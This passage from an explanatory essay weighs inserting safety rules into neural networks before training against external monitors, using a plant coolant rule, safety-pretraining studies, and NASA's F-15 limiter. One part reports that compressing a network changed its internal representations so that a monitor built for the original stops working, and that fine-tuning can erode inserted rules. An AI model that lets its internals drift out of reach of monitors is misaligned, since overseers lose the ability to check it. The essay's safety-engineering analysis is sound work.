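The best direct evidence comes from smaller networks of a different type. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) compiled graph-search algorithms into graph neural networks, which pass information along the links between nodes. Their smallest network for finding shortest paths has about 500 parameters, and a larger version has about five million. Further training could move the compiled networks away from the correct solution, depending on the random order of the training examples. They cite Honghua Zhang and colleagues (2022),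 who compiled a logic algorithm into a transformer and found that further training also led it away from the correct solution.

These results are directly relevant to symbolic insertion, and in one respect they are more worrying than the drift of the coolant rule. The coolant unit lost its rule on data that contained no emergencies, but Saldyt and Kambhampati's benchmark takes its examples from the correct algorithms, so the data should have supported the compiled program.

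Saldyt and Kambhampati expected instability because compiled weights are artificial. Most of them are zero, and single numbers carry essential information. For example, if a network copies a stored distance from one step to the next with a weight of exactly 1, and training changes that weight to 0.99, the distance shrinks by about 15% over 16 steps. Whether a rule survives fine-tuning depends on the order of the data, so an engineer who finds it intact after one run has tested only one of many possible orders.

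A network can also keep a program's behavior while changing how it works. Lindner and colleagues compressed their compiled networks by training a single projection that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all other weights frozen. The training error also penalized differences between the two networks' layer outputs. Even so, the compressed sorting network reached nearly perfect accuracy while its layer outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The original network stored each number's target position as a pattern of on and off values, and the compressed one apparently stored it as a single number. A monitor designed to read the original pattern would no longer work on the compressed network.

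The compression also discarded dimensions for letters that didn't affect the answer. This is harmless for counting "x", but in the plant program, compression could discard the dimensions for a word like "dry" because that word never appears in the training messages.

Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Neural Compilation*, deliberately accept this kind of loss. They compile a program and then train it to run faster, judging its correctness only on a chosen distribution of inputs. If that distribution contains no emergencies, training may remove the steps that handle them, and the program would still be correct by the method's standard.

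In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) compile a program with Tracr, then train GPT-2-large, a language model from 2019, until its activations contain the program's variables in a readable form. This is a weaker kind of insertion because the model only imitates the compiled network. On ordinary test cases, the model's accuracy was 99.9% for checking brackets, 99.2% for counting and 95.0% for addition. Plain fine-tuning did slightly better on all three.

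The results were much more uneven on unusual inputs:

| Test | Imitating the program | Plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets, three times the length | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Brackets, almost balanced | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Counting, three times the length | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Counting, only "x" in the text | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Addition, four-digit numbers | 0.9% | 6.6% |

On brackets, the program seems to have helped the model in a way that plain fine-tuning did not. On counting and addition, the model was almost always right on familiar inputs but failed on most unusual ones. Hazards are unusual inputs, so the results on unusual inputs are the ones that matter for a hazard rule.

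Vergara-Browne and Soto also checked for catastrophic forgetting by testing whether inserting the program damaged the model's other skills, and found little sign that it did. For a hazard rule, it matters more whether the model still follows the program after training on something else.

There is little evidence of this kind partly because few compilers for transformers are designed to support further training. *Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries* (2024) notes that modern methods focus on interpretability, can't express every program, or don't allow further training. The accuracy figures for the circuits in Granite and Qwen also describe the models as compiled, before any later fine-tuning. Engineers could freeze such a circuit, but the rest of the model might still learn to ignore its output, as the shutdown unit did when only the coolant unit was frozen.

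### Safety material in the training text

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Instruction tuning then teaches it to answer requests, and other developers may fine-tune it further for a particular job. Developers can add safety material at any stage, as text about dangers or as examples of the right response.

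This is only analogous to rule insertion. Nobody sets a weight to match a rule, and the network may learn the rule partly, wrongly or not at all. Engineers can't check the rule beforehand because it enters the network through training. These studies can show whether safe behavior learned early persists through later, ordinary training.

One of the methods in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) rewrites harmful web text as a conversation between a parent and a middle-school child. The parent explains why each troubling idea is sensitive, and every sentence has to be safe even out of context. The model still learns about the topic, together with the reasons for caution.

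In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested when to introduce such material. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The models were trained only on text rated as safe until the starting point, when rewritten harmful text and examples of refusing dangerous requests were added to the mix. In one version, a special tag also marked harmful passages.

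| Safety material starts after | Tokens from the mix with safety material | Average score on general ability tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of pretraining | 600 billion | 37.2% |
| 20% | 480 billion | 36.7% |
| 60% | 240 billion | 35.6% |
| 100% (never) | 0 | 36.1% |

All the models then received the same instruction tuning, which included safety examples. This makes the last row a useful control, because any safety advantage over it should come from pretraining. To test persistence, Sam and colleagues fine-tuned the models for one pass through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to safety, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

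With standard text generation, the safest models before the mathematics training were those given safety material starting 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. After the mathematics training, the safest were those given it from about 20%. The model pretrained only on safe text was the least safe immediately after pretraining, so excluding dangerous material was not enough to make it refuse harmful requests.

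The ranking changed when Sam and colleagues used SafeBeam, a generation method that keeps ten candidate continuations and discards the half that the model predicts are most likely to lead to the harmful-content tag. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% was best at every stage, including after the mathematics training. So the best time to start depends on how the finished model generates text, and isn't always the earliest. This isn't evidence against inserting symbolic rules before training, because a KBANN network doesn't have to learn a language before it can follow a rule.

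An earlier start also means more safety material, so the effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate. Sam and colleagues point out that more material didn't consistently produce safer models, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. For standard generation, they averaged over five samples of each model's output, which doesn't show how much the results would vary if they repeated the pretraining. Fine-tuning for one pass through a set of mathematics problems is a milder test than months of updates. The study supports the claim that early safety material can improve behavior after ordinary fine-tuning, but is much weaker evidence for the exact figure of 20%.

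*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also adds synthetic text to the pretraining mix. It reports that this improves the tendencies a model has when later training begins and only marginally affects general ability, and it presents the method as a complement to later safety training. The method requires no new architecture, so it is much easier to adopt than a compiled circuit.

In all these studies, the desired behavior is a way of responding to text. A model that refuses to explain how to sabotage a plant may still overlook a stopped coolant pump in a log, because refusal depends on recognizing a dangerous request rather than a dangerous state. The persistence of refusal is therefore only weak evidence that the coolant rule would persist.

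### Reciting a rule and following it

Suppose a language model's training data contains the rule "if the temperature is high and coolant is not flowing, shut down" many times. The model can probably complete the sentence and explain the reason for the rule. An operator then gives it a log containing "TI-204: 191 °C, FI-112: 0.0 L/min" and asks for the next action. To follow the rule, the model has to identify FI-112 as the coolant flow meter, classify 191 °C as high, and act on both facts. Reciting the rule requires none of these steps, so fine-tuning could make the model worse at applying the rule even if it still recites it perfectly.

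The checks that work for small networks are little help with large language models. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 possible 20-token inputs, too many for rule extraction to cover. Formal verification requires a precise description of the hazardous inputs, but nobody can write down every text that describes a hot vessel without coolant. Engineers could verify a compiled circuit on its own fixed inputs, but not how the model processes free text.

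They therefore have to compare three kinds of evidence, namely what the model says about the rule, what it does in test emergencies, and whether its activations distinguish emergencies from normal operation. For the activations, they can use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one property from a network's internal numbers. Different results suggest different faults:

| States the rule? | Orders the shutdown? | Probe detects emergencies? | Possible explanation |
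|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | The model knows the sentence but doesn't recognize the emergency in the readings |
| Yes | No | Yes | The model registers the emergency but doesn't use that information |
| Yes | Yes | No | The probe is too simple, or the shutdown depends on something else, such as the layout of the test logs |
| No | Yes | Yes | The model learned the behavior from examples and can't put it into words |

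The study of pretraining contains a result much like the second row. Sam and colleagues trained probes to separate safe from harmful web passages. The probes worked best on models that had received tagged safety material from the start. Those models were the safest only with SafeBeam rather than standard generation. SafeBeam uses the model's own prediction of the harmful-content tag to choose between continuations. This suggests that the models held information about harm that standard generation didn't fully use. The comparison is indirect, because the probes classified web passages while the safety tests used harmful requests.

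A network's good behavior doesn't show how it works, either. Saldyt and Kambhampati trained ordinary networks on breadth-first search, which explores a graph level by level. The best networks scored above 99%, but their attention patterns resembled the true algorithm only slightly in the early steps and then diverged from it. A different mechanism is acceptable if it gives the right output in every emergency, but a test suite can't confirm that because it contains only some emergencies.

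A probe can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it. Vergara-Browne and Soto tested whether a model used its inserted program's variables by adding noise to the activations that held them. Accuracy fell far more than when they added noise in random directions, so the model was relying on those variables. Engineers could do the same with the activations that represent missing coolant and see whether the shutdown decision changes. This is harder in a large model that nobody compiled. Stan and colleagues list measuring such causal links at scale among the field's open problems, along with verifying the explanations that models generate.

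As with small networks, engineers would need to run these tests before and after fine-tuning, and on a second model that never received the rule. That comparison is harder to interpret with language models because public text already contains many warnings about hot vessels without coolant, so both models may shut the plant down. A rule that holds at only one plant, such as "if valve 17 is closed, don't start pump 3", would make a clearer test. Neither model could have learned it from the web, so any difference between them would have to come from the material the engineers added.

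## Does the method justify trusting a network in a safety-critical role?

Suppose engineers want to install the plant controller with the coolant rule in its weights and nothing else to shut the plant down. Their safety case would depend on six premises:

1. The engineers know the hazards that matter.
2. The rules state those hazards correctly.
3. Insertion puts the rules into the network faithfully.
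4. Learning preserves the rules.
5. If learning damages a rule anyway, a check reveals it in time.
6. The rest of the plant acts correctly on the network's output.

### The evidence for each premise

Hazard studies, accident records and independent reviewers can support the claim that a list of hazards is complete, but nobody can prove it. Every safety system has this problem, including a relay that cuts power to a heater, but an incomplete list does more harm with a network. A relay does only what its designer wired it to do, whereas training can teach a network to do something hazardous, such as switching off a working pump, that no earlier study of the plant could have listed.

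Engineers can test the rules before insertion by running them against past incidents and a simulator. But a correct rule can become wrong later. If the plant starts making a product that decomposes at 170 °C, a shutdown at 180 °C comes too late. Engineers can't count on learning to correct the threshold, because under the fourth premise they are also counting on learning not to change the rule.

The third premise is the easiest to support, at least for small networks, because a proof or an exhaustive test can settle it. The remaining doubt is whether the plant runs the network the engineers checked. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) recommends checking that loading a trained network into the aircraft doesn't change its weights.

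To support the fourth premise, engineers need compliance tests before and after training, or a proof about every reachable set of weights if the network keeps learning in use. The main objection is that further learning can gradually erode an inserted rule, as it did the coolant rule. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) similarly warns that a model that keeps learning may overemphasize common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions, and that its behavior gradually moves away from what engineers verified. Engineers can reply that they will freeze or constrain the relevant weights. This can work, but the protection then comes from the constraint, and insertion only supplies the initial weights.

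Engineers can test the fifth premise by damaging the rule on purpose. They could make 200 copies of the network, each with a different fault in the coolant rule, and count how many faults their check catches. If it misses ten, it catches about 95% of faults like these. Real training may produce faults the engineers didn't think of, but a proof over all hazardous inputs would cover those too.

If engineers can prove that the finished network obeys the coolant rule on every hazardous input, they no longer need the third and fourth premises, because it doesn't matter how the network came to obey the rule. A network with no inserted rules would deserve the same trust if they could prove the same thing about it. Inserting rules may still help by making such a proof more likely to succeed.

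Engineers can test the sixth premise during commissioning by stopping the coolant, with the vessel safely empty and a simulated high temperature, and timing how long the heater takes to switch off. The test matters because even a correct signal from the network won't switch off the heater if the relay sticks. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) argue in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that safety considerations are meaningful only within the wider system and its operating environment.

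Small doubts about the premises add up. If an engineer is 95% sure of each of the six premises, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all six are true is only about 74%. The chance could be higher if the doubts overlap, but never above 95%.

### Evidence about the product and the process

The York researchers distinguish two kinds of safety argument. A process argument for the coolant controller might be that a qualified team reviewed the code and documented every training run. A product argument might be a demonstration that the controller orders a shutdown whenever the temperature reading is high and no coolant is flowing. The researchers consider process arguments weak, and they criticize an earlier set of certification requirements for neural networks because it covered matters such as team management and coding with no explanation of how these made the network's behavior safer.

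The York researchers also criticize relying on good performance. Other researchers had achieved very low error rates by combining several networks, each developed differently for the same task. But they could analyze each network only as a black box, by its inputs and outputs, so they couldn't explain why it wouldn't produce a hazardous output. The York researchers want to use readable rules to explain this.

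For the coolant rule, a proof that the trained network complies is stronger evidence than a record of how it was trained, because a network can lose the rule during a well-documented training run. Rules extracted from the trained network are also evidence about the network itself, but they are weaker than a proof because they help only as far as they match the network's behavior in the hazardous region.

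But product evidence can't support the whole safety case. Inspecting a network can't show whether the engineers overlooked a hazard, so the first premise depends on how carefully they looked. A proof about one set of weights also can't support the safety of a deployed controller unless version records show that the controller uses those weights. *Generating the Evidence Necessary to Support Machine Learning Safety Claims* (2020) takes a broader approach than the York group. It uses a model of the development process to find where hazardous errors could enter, and it proposes combining product, process and goal-based measures.

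The York researchers also thought that standards were moving towards excluding process arguments. This doesn't seem to have happened, as the 2024 ISO/IEC report has a clause on processes and methodologies.

### Securing safety outside the network

An external monitor reduces the need to trust the network itself, because it keeps the system out of unsafe states even if the specification or code still contains mistakes. Such a monitor is called a "safety bag" in IEC 61508-7, part of the main international standard for functional safety. According to the York researchers, that standard allowed neural networks in safety-critical systems only at the lowest of its four safety integrity levels.

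Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that engineers should first look for a system design that needs as little trust in the AI as possible, so that its failures are less dangerous. Like the York researchers, they don't think black-box testing is enough. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, a common target for the most critical aircraft functions, engineers would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. The York researchers respond to this problem by making the network readable.

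They think making the network itself safe has serious drawbacks. Engineers would have to choose simpler techniques or restrict what the network learns, and the restrictions would probably have to be conservative. A monitor on the network's output also has a drawback, because it rejects anything it can't approve, even when the network's solution is better than a conventional controller's.

Winther and Fredriksen's approach depends on what the system already contains. If the plant has an independent trip system that shuts it down in an emergency, engineers can add the network, keep the old control logic, and add a monitor that selects which of the two is in charge in each control cycle. If the network malfunctions, the monitor returns control to the old logic, and if that fails, the trip system can still shut the plant down. Winther and Fredriksen therefore treat a malfunctioning network in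 this design as a reliability problem rather than a safety problem. The engineers still have to show that the new parts can't interfere with the trip system.

A plant without an independent trip is harder. The monitor and the old logic then have to keep it safe together, and the engineers have to show that:

- the monitor detects trouble and hands over control before the plant becomes unsafe;
- the old logic can avoid an unsafe state from that point;
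- neither the network nor the monitor can make the old logic fail.

Winther and Fredriksen consider this workable in many situations, depending on how fast the system can change state. In both designs, the network can keep learning, because the safety argument doesn't depend on its weights.

The paper argues from principles and existing methods and reports no experiment. Its main example is less convincing than its general argument. It suggests that a car could use AI for cruise control, simple rules with radar or lidar to avoid collisions, and a cable in the road to stay in its lane. Few roads have such a cable, and the paper later names autonomous driving as a case where AI may be the only realistic option.

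### The coolant rule inside and outside

If engineers can state the coolant rule exactly, they can enforce it with a relay or a few lines of ordinary code. Most of the premises that are hard to support then become much easier:

| Premise | Rule in the network | Rule in an external monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The hazards are known | Required | Required |
| The rule is correct | Required | Required |
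| The implementation is faithful | The weights must reproduce the rule | Engineers can check a short program or circuit |
| Learning preserves the rule | Required | Doesn't arise, since the monitor doesn't learn |
| A check reveals a loss | Requires verification or many tests after every change to the weights | Requires routine tests for broken parts |
| The system acts on the output | Required | Required, and the monitor must be able to override the network in time |

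For this rule, the monitor is clearly better. The inserted rule could serve as an additional safeguard, but engineers shouldn't rely on it alone.

Inserting a rule into a network could give smoother control than a monitor, which acts abruptly, but only if the rule calls for a gradual response. The coolant rule doesn't, because it requires the same abrupt shutdown whether it is in the network or the monitor. A rule such as "if coolant flow is falling, reduce the heat" does. Suppose a partly blocked filter cuts the flow by half. A network with this second rule might reduce the heater from 60% to 30% and keep the plant running, while one without it might keep heating until the monitor shuts the plant down. Engineers could insert the second rule and let training adjust it, without having to guarantee that it survives, because the coolant rule would stay in the monitor.

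Another reply is that inserted rules help a network learn from little data, which a monitor can't do. The Wisconsin results support this for ordinary operation, but they aren't evidence that a rule about a rare emergency will hold.

A better argument for insertion is that no trip system works every time. Suppose the plant's trip fails once in 1,000 demands, and a network without inserted rules causes 12 demands a year. The trip then fails about once in 83 years. If inserted rules reduce the demands to three a year, it fails about once in 333 years. Fewer interruptions can therefore mean fewer accidents, so reliability and safety are less separate than Winther and Fredriksen suggest. The benefit is smaller if the network and the trip share a weakness, such as relying on the same faulty flow meter.

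Insertion also looks more attractive when ordinary code can't evaluate the rule's conditions. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that must identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 meters away. But an inserted rule would depend on learned recognition too. A radar that reacts to any obstacle may still be the better safeguard, because it doesn't have to identify the obstacle.

### How NASA cleared the F-15 to fly

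NASA's F-15 program faced a similar choice with a network that learned in flight. Researchers had extracted rules from the dynamic cell structure network used in an early version of the system. A later version used a different type of network. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes a clearance process that did not rely on inserted or extracted rules.

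Engineers simulated control surfaces that locked or responded wrongly in flight, and the later networks learned to compensate. A mathematical proof guaranteed that the weights and the control error would stay within bounds, but it didn't cover faults in the research computer that ran the networks. That computer had no redundant backup, so the team still prepared for an arbitrary wrong command.

The worst case they considered was a "hardover", a rapid and sustained command to move a control surface. To protect against it, they put safety monitors in the aircraft's own flight control computers. These monitors could disconnect the network and return to the conventional control laws. The pilot also required that no disconnection change the aircraft's acceleration by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways.

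The first monitor compared measurements such as speed, altitude and acceleration with fixed limits. When the engineers simulated a hardover that pitched the nose up, the monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the monitor never reacted, because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit. Larson and colleagues judged both responses unacceptable.

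They therefore added a "floating limiter", which acts on the network's commands without waiting for the aircraft to respond. It surrounds each command with a moving window. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the control surfaces allow, but the window moves slowly. If a command keeps moving in one direction, it reaches the edge, where the limiter slows the command and stops the network from learning. If the command stays at the edge too long (a tenth of a second for pitch), the limiter disconnects the network. With this limiter, the acceleration reached only about 2.3 g.

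The first monitor failed the first of Winther and Fredriksen's tests because it handed over control too late. They note that monitoring the system's state gives the network the most freedom, because the monitor can wait until the last possible moment to intervene. An F-15 changes state too quickly for a monitor to wait that long. A chemical plant is usually slower, but engineers could use the same idea by limiting how fast the network may increase the heater's power.

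The team also checked whether the limiter would protect the airframe. They simulated standard maneuvers repeatedly, inserting a hardover half a second later in each run, so a 20-second maneuver required 40 runs. They flew a test condition only if the load stayed within 80% of the design limit, either in every run or in further simulations with recorded pilot inputs. In one simulated failure of the canards (small forward wings), a hardover caused about 2.5 g with the limiter and 11 g without it. Without the limiter, the load on part of the fuselage exceeded twice the design limit.

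The limiter was sometimes too strict. In some simulations of the most severe failures, it disconnected the network almost immediately, although an adaptive network should be most useful in these cases. The engineers overcame this by using recorded inputs from a human pilot, who could compensate for the aircraft's reduced stability.

The program's engineers also wrote test procedures for each software requirement, had a witness check the results, and found that simulations matched the flights well. This is good evidence that a team can fly a learning network behind a carefully tested limiter. It is weaker evidence for an airliner, because this was a research aircraft that flew within chosen limits while engineers watched from a control room. It is also little evidence that the network itself can be relied on. In their 2002 guide, Mackall and colleagues gave detailed checks for networks with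 fixed weights, but noted that NASA was still researching how to verify networks that learn in flight.

### Current standards and guidance

In its 2024 report, ISO/IEC notes that mature functional safety standards don't yet cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It also repeats the priorities of the IEC 61508 series, under which engineers should first make the design inherently safe, then add guards and protective devices, and then inform users about the remaining risk. For the plant, a smaller batch that can't overheat dangerously would therefore be better than any coolant rule, wherever engineers put the rule.

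The report covers AI inside safety functions and, separately, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI. It has clauses on detecting when to switch away from an AI component and on using a supervision function with constraints to keep behavior within safe limits. None of its headings concerns inserting rules before training.

The British Standards Institution lists the ISO/IEC report as current, but the report sets no requirements. A planned series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set them. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, includes conventional safety functions for AI systems in the planned scope. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

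For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) covers safety requirements, data, and the choice of architectural and development measures. It doesn't focus on the details of particular AI methods, so a manufacturer relying on inserted rules would have to justify them itself. The 2024 edition is the published one, but ISO (2026) lists proposals from February for two new parts, on definitions and general requirements.

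The AMLAS guidance from Hawkins and colleagues, also at York, is closer to the premises above. Its six stages lead from a learned component's safety requirements to its deployment, and each adds to a safety case. But it assumes that a separate process has already identified the system's safety requirements correctly, so the first two premises are largely outside its scope. It also focuses on networks that finish learning before use. Hawkins and colleagues note that engineers may need less assurance for the network if a component that doesn't learn provides redundancy. This fits well with putting the coolant rule in a monitor.

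The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, worked with the company Daedalean on two neural network projects in 2020 and 2021. The first examined how far existing aviation guidance applies to these networks and proposed a W-shaped development process. For guidance on monitors, Winther and Fredriksen point to a 2021 practice from the standards body ASTM International that describes how to bound the behavior of complex aircraft functions while they run.

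### Measured reductions in harm

No deployed system or published study appears to have shown that inserting rules before training reduces hazardous outcomes. The York engine results came from a simulation, and the F-15 results concern a limiter. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, by Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, presents a highway case study that aims to guarantee that a network never suggests moving right when another vehicle is there. Such a guarantee would be valuable, but it concerns the network's suggestions rather than accidents on the road.

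Accidents are too rare for researchers to measure the benefit directly. Suppose inserted rules halve the rate of a serious accident from one in 100 years of operation to one in 200. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 4,600 years of operation with the rules and another 4,600 without them, spread over many plants.

They could instead count how often the external monitor has to intervene. If the inserted rules reduced interventions from 12 a year to three, a single plant could probably show the difference after running for about 16 months with the rules and 16 months without them. The trip system would protect the plant throughout the experiment, so its safety would not depend on the inserted rules.
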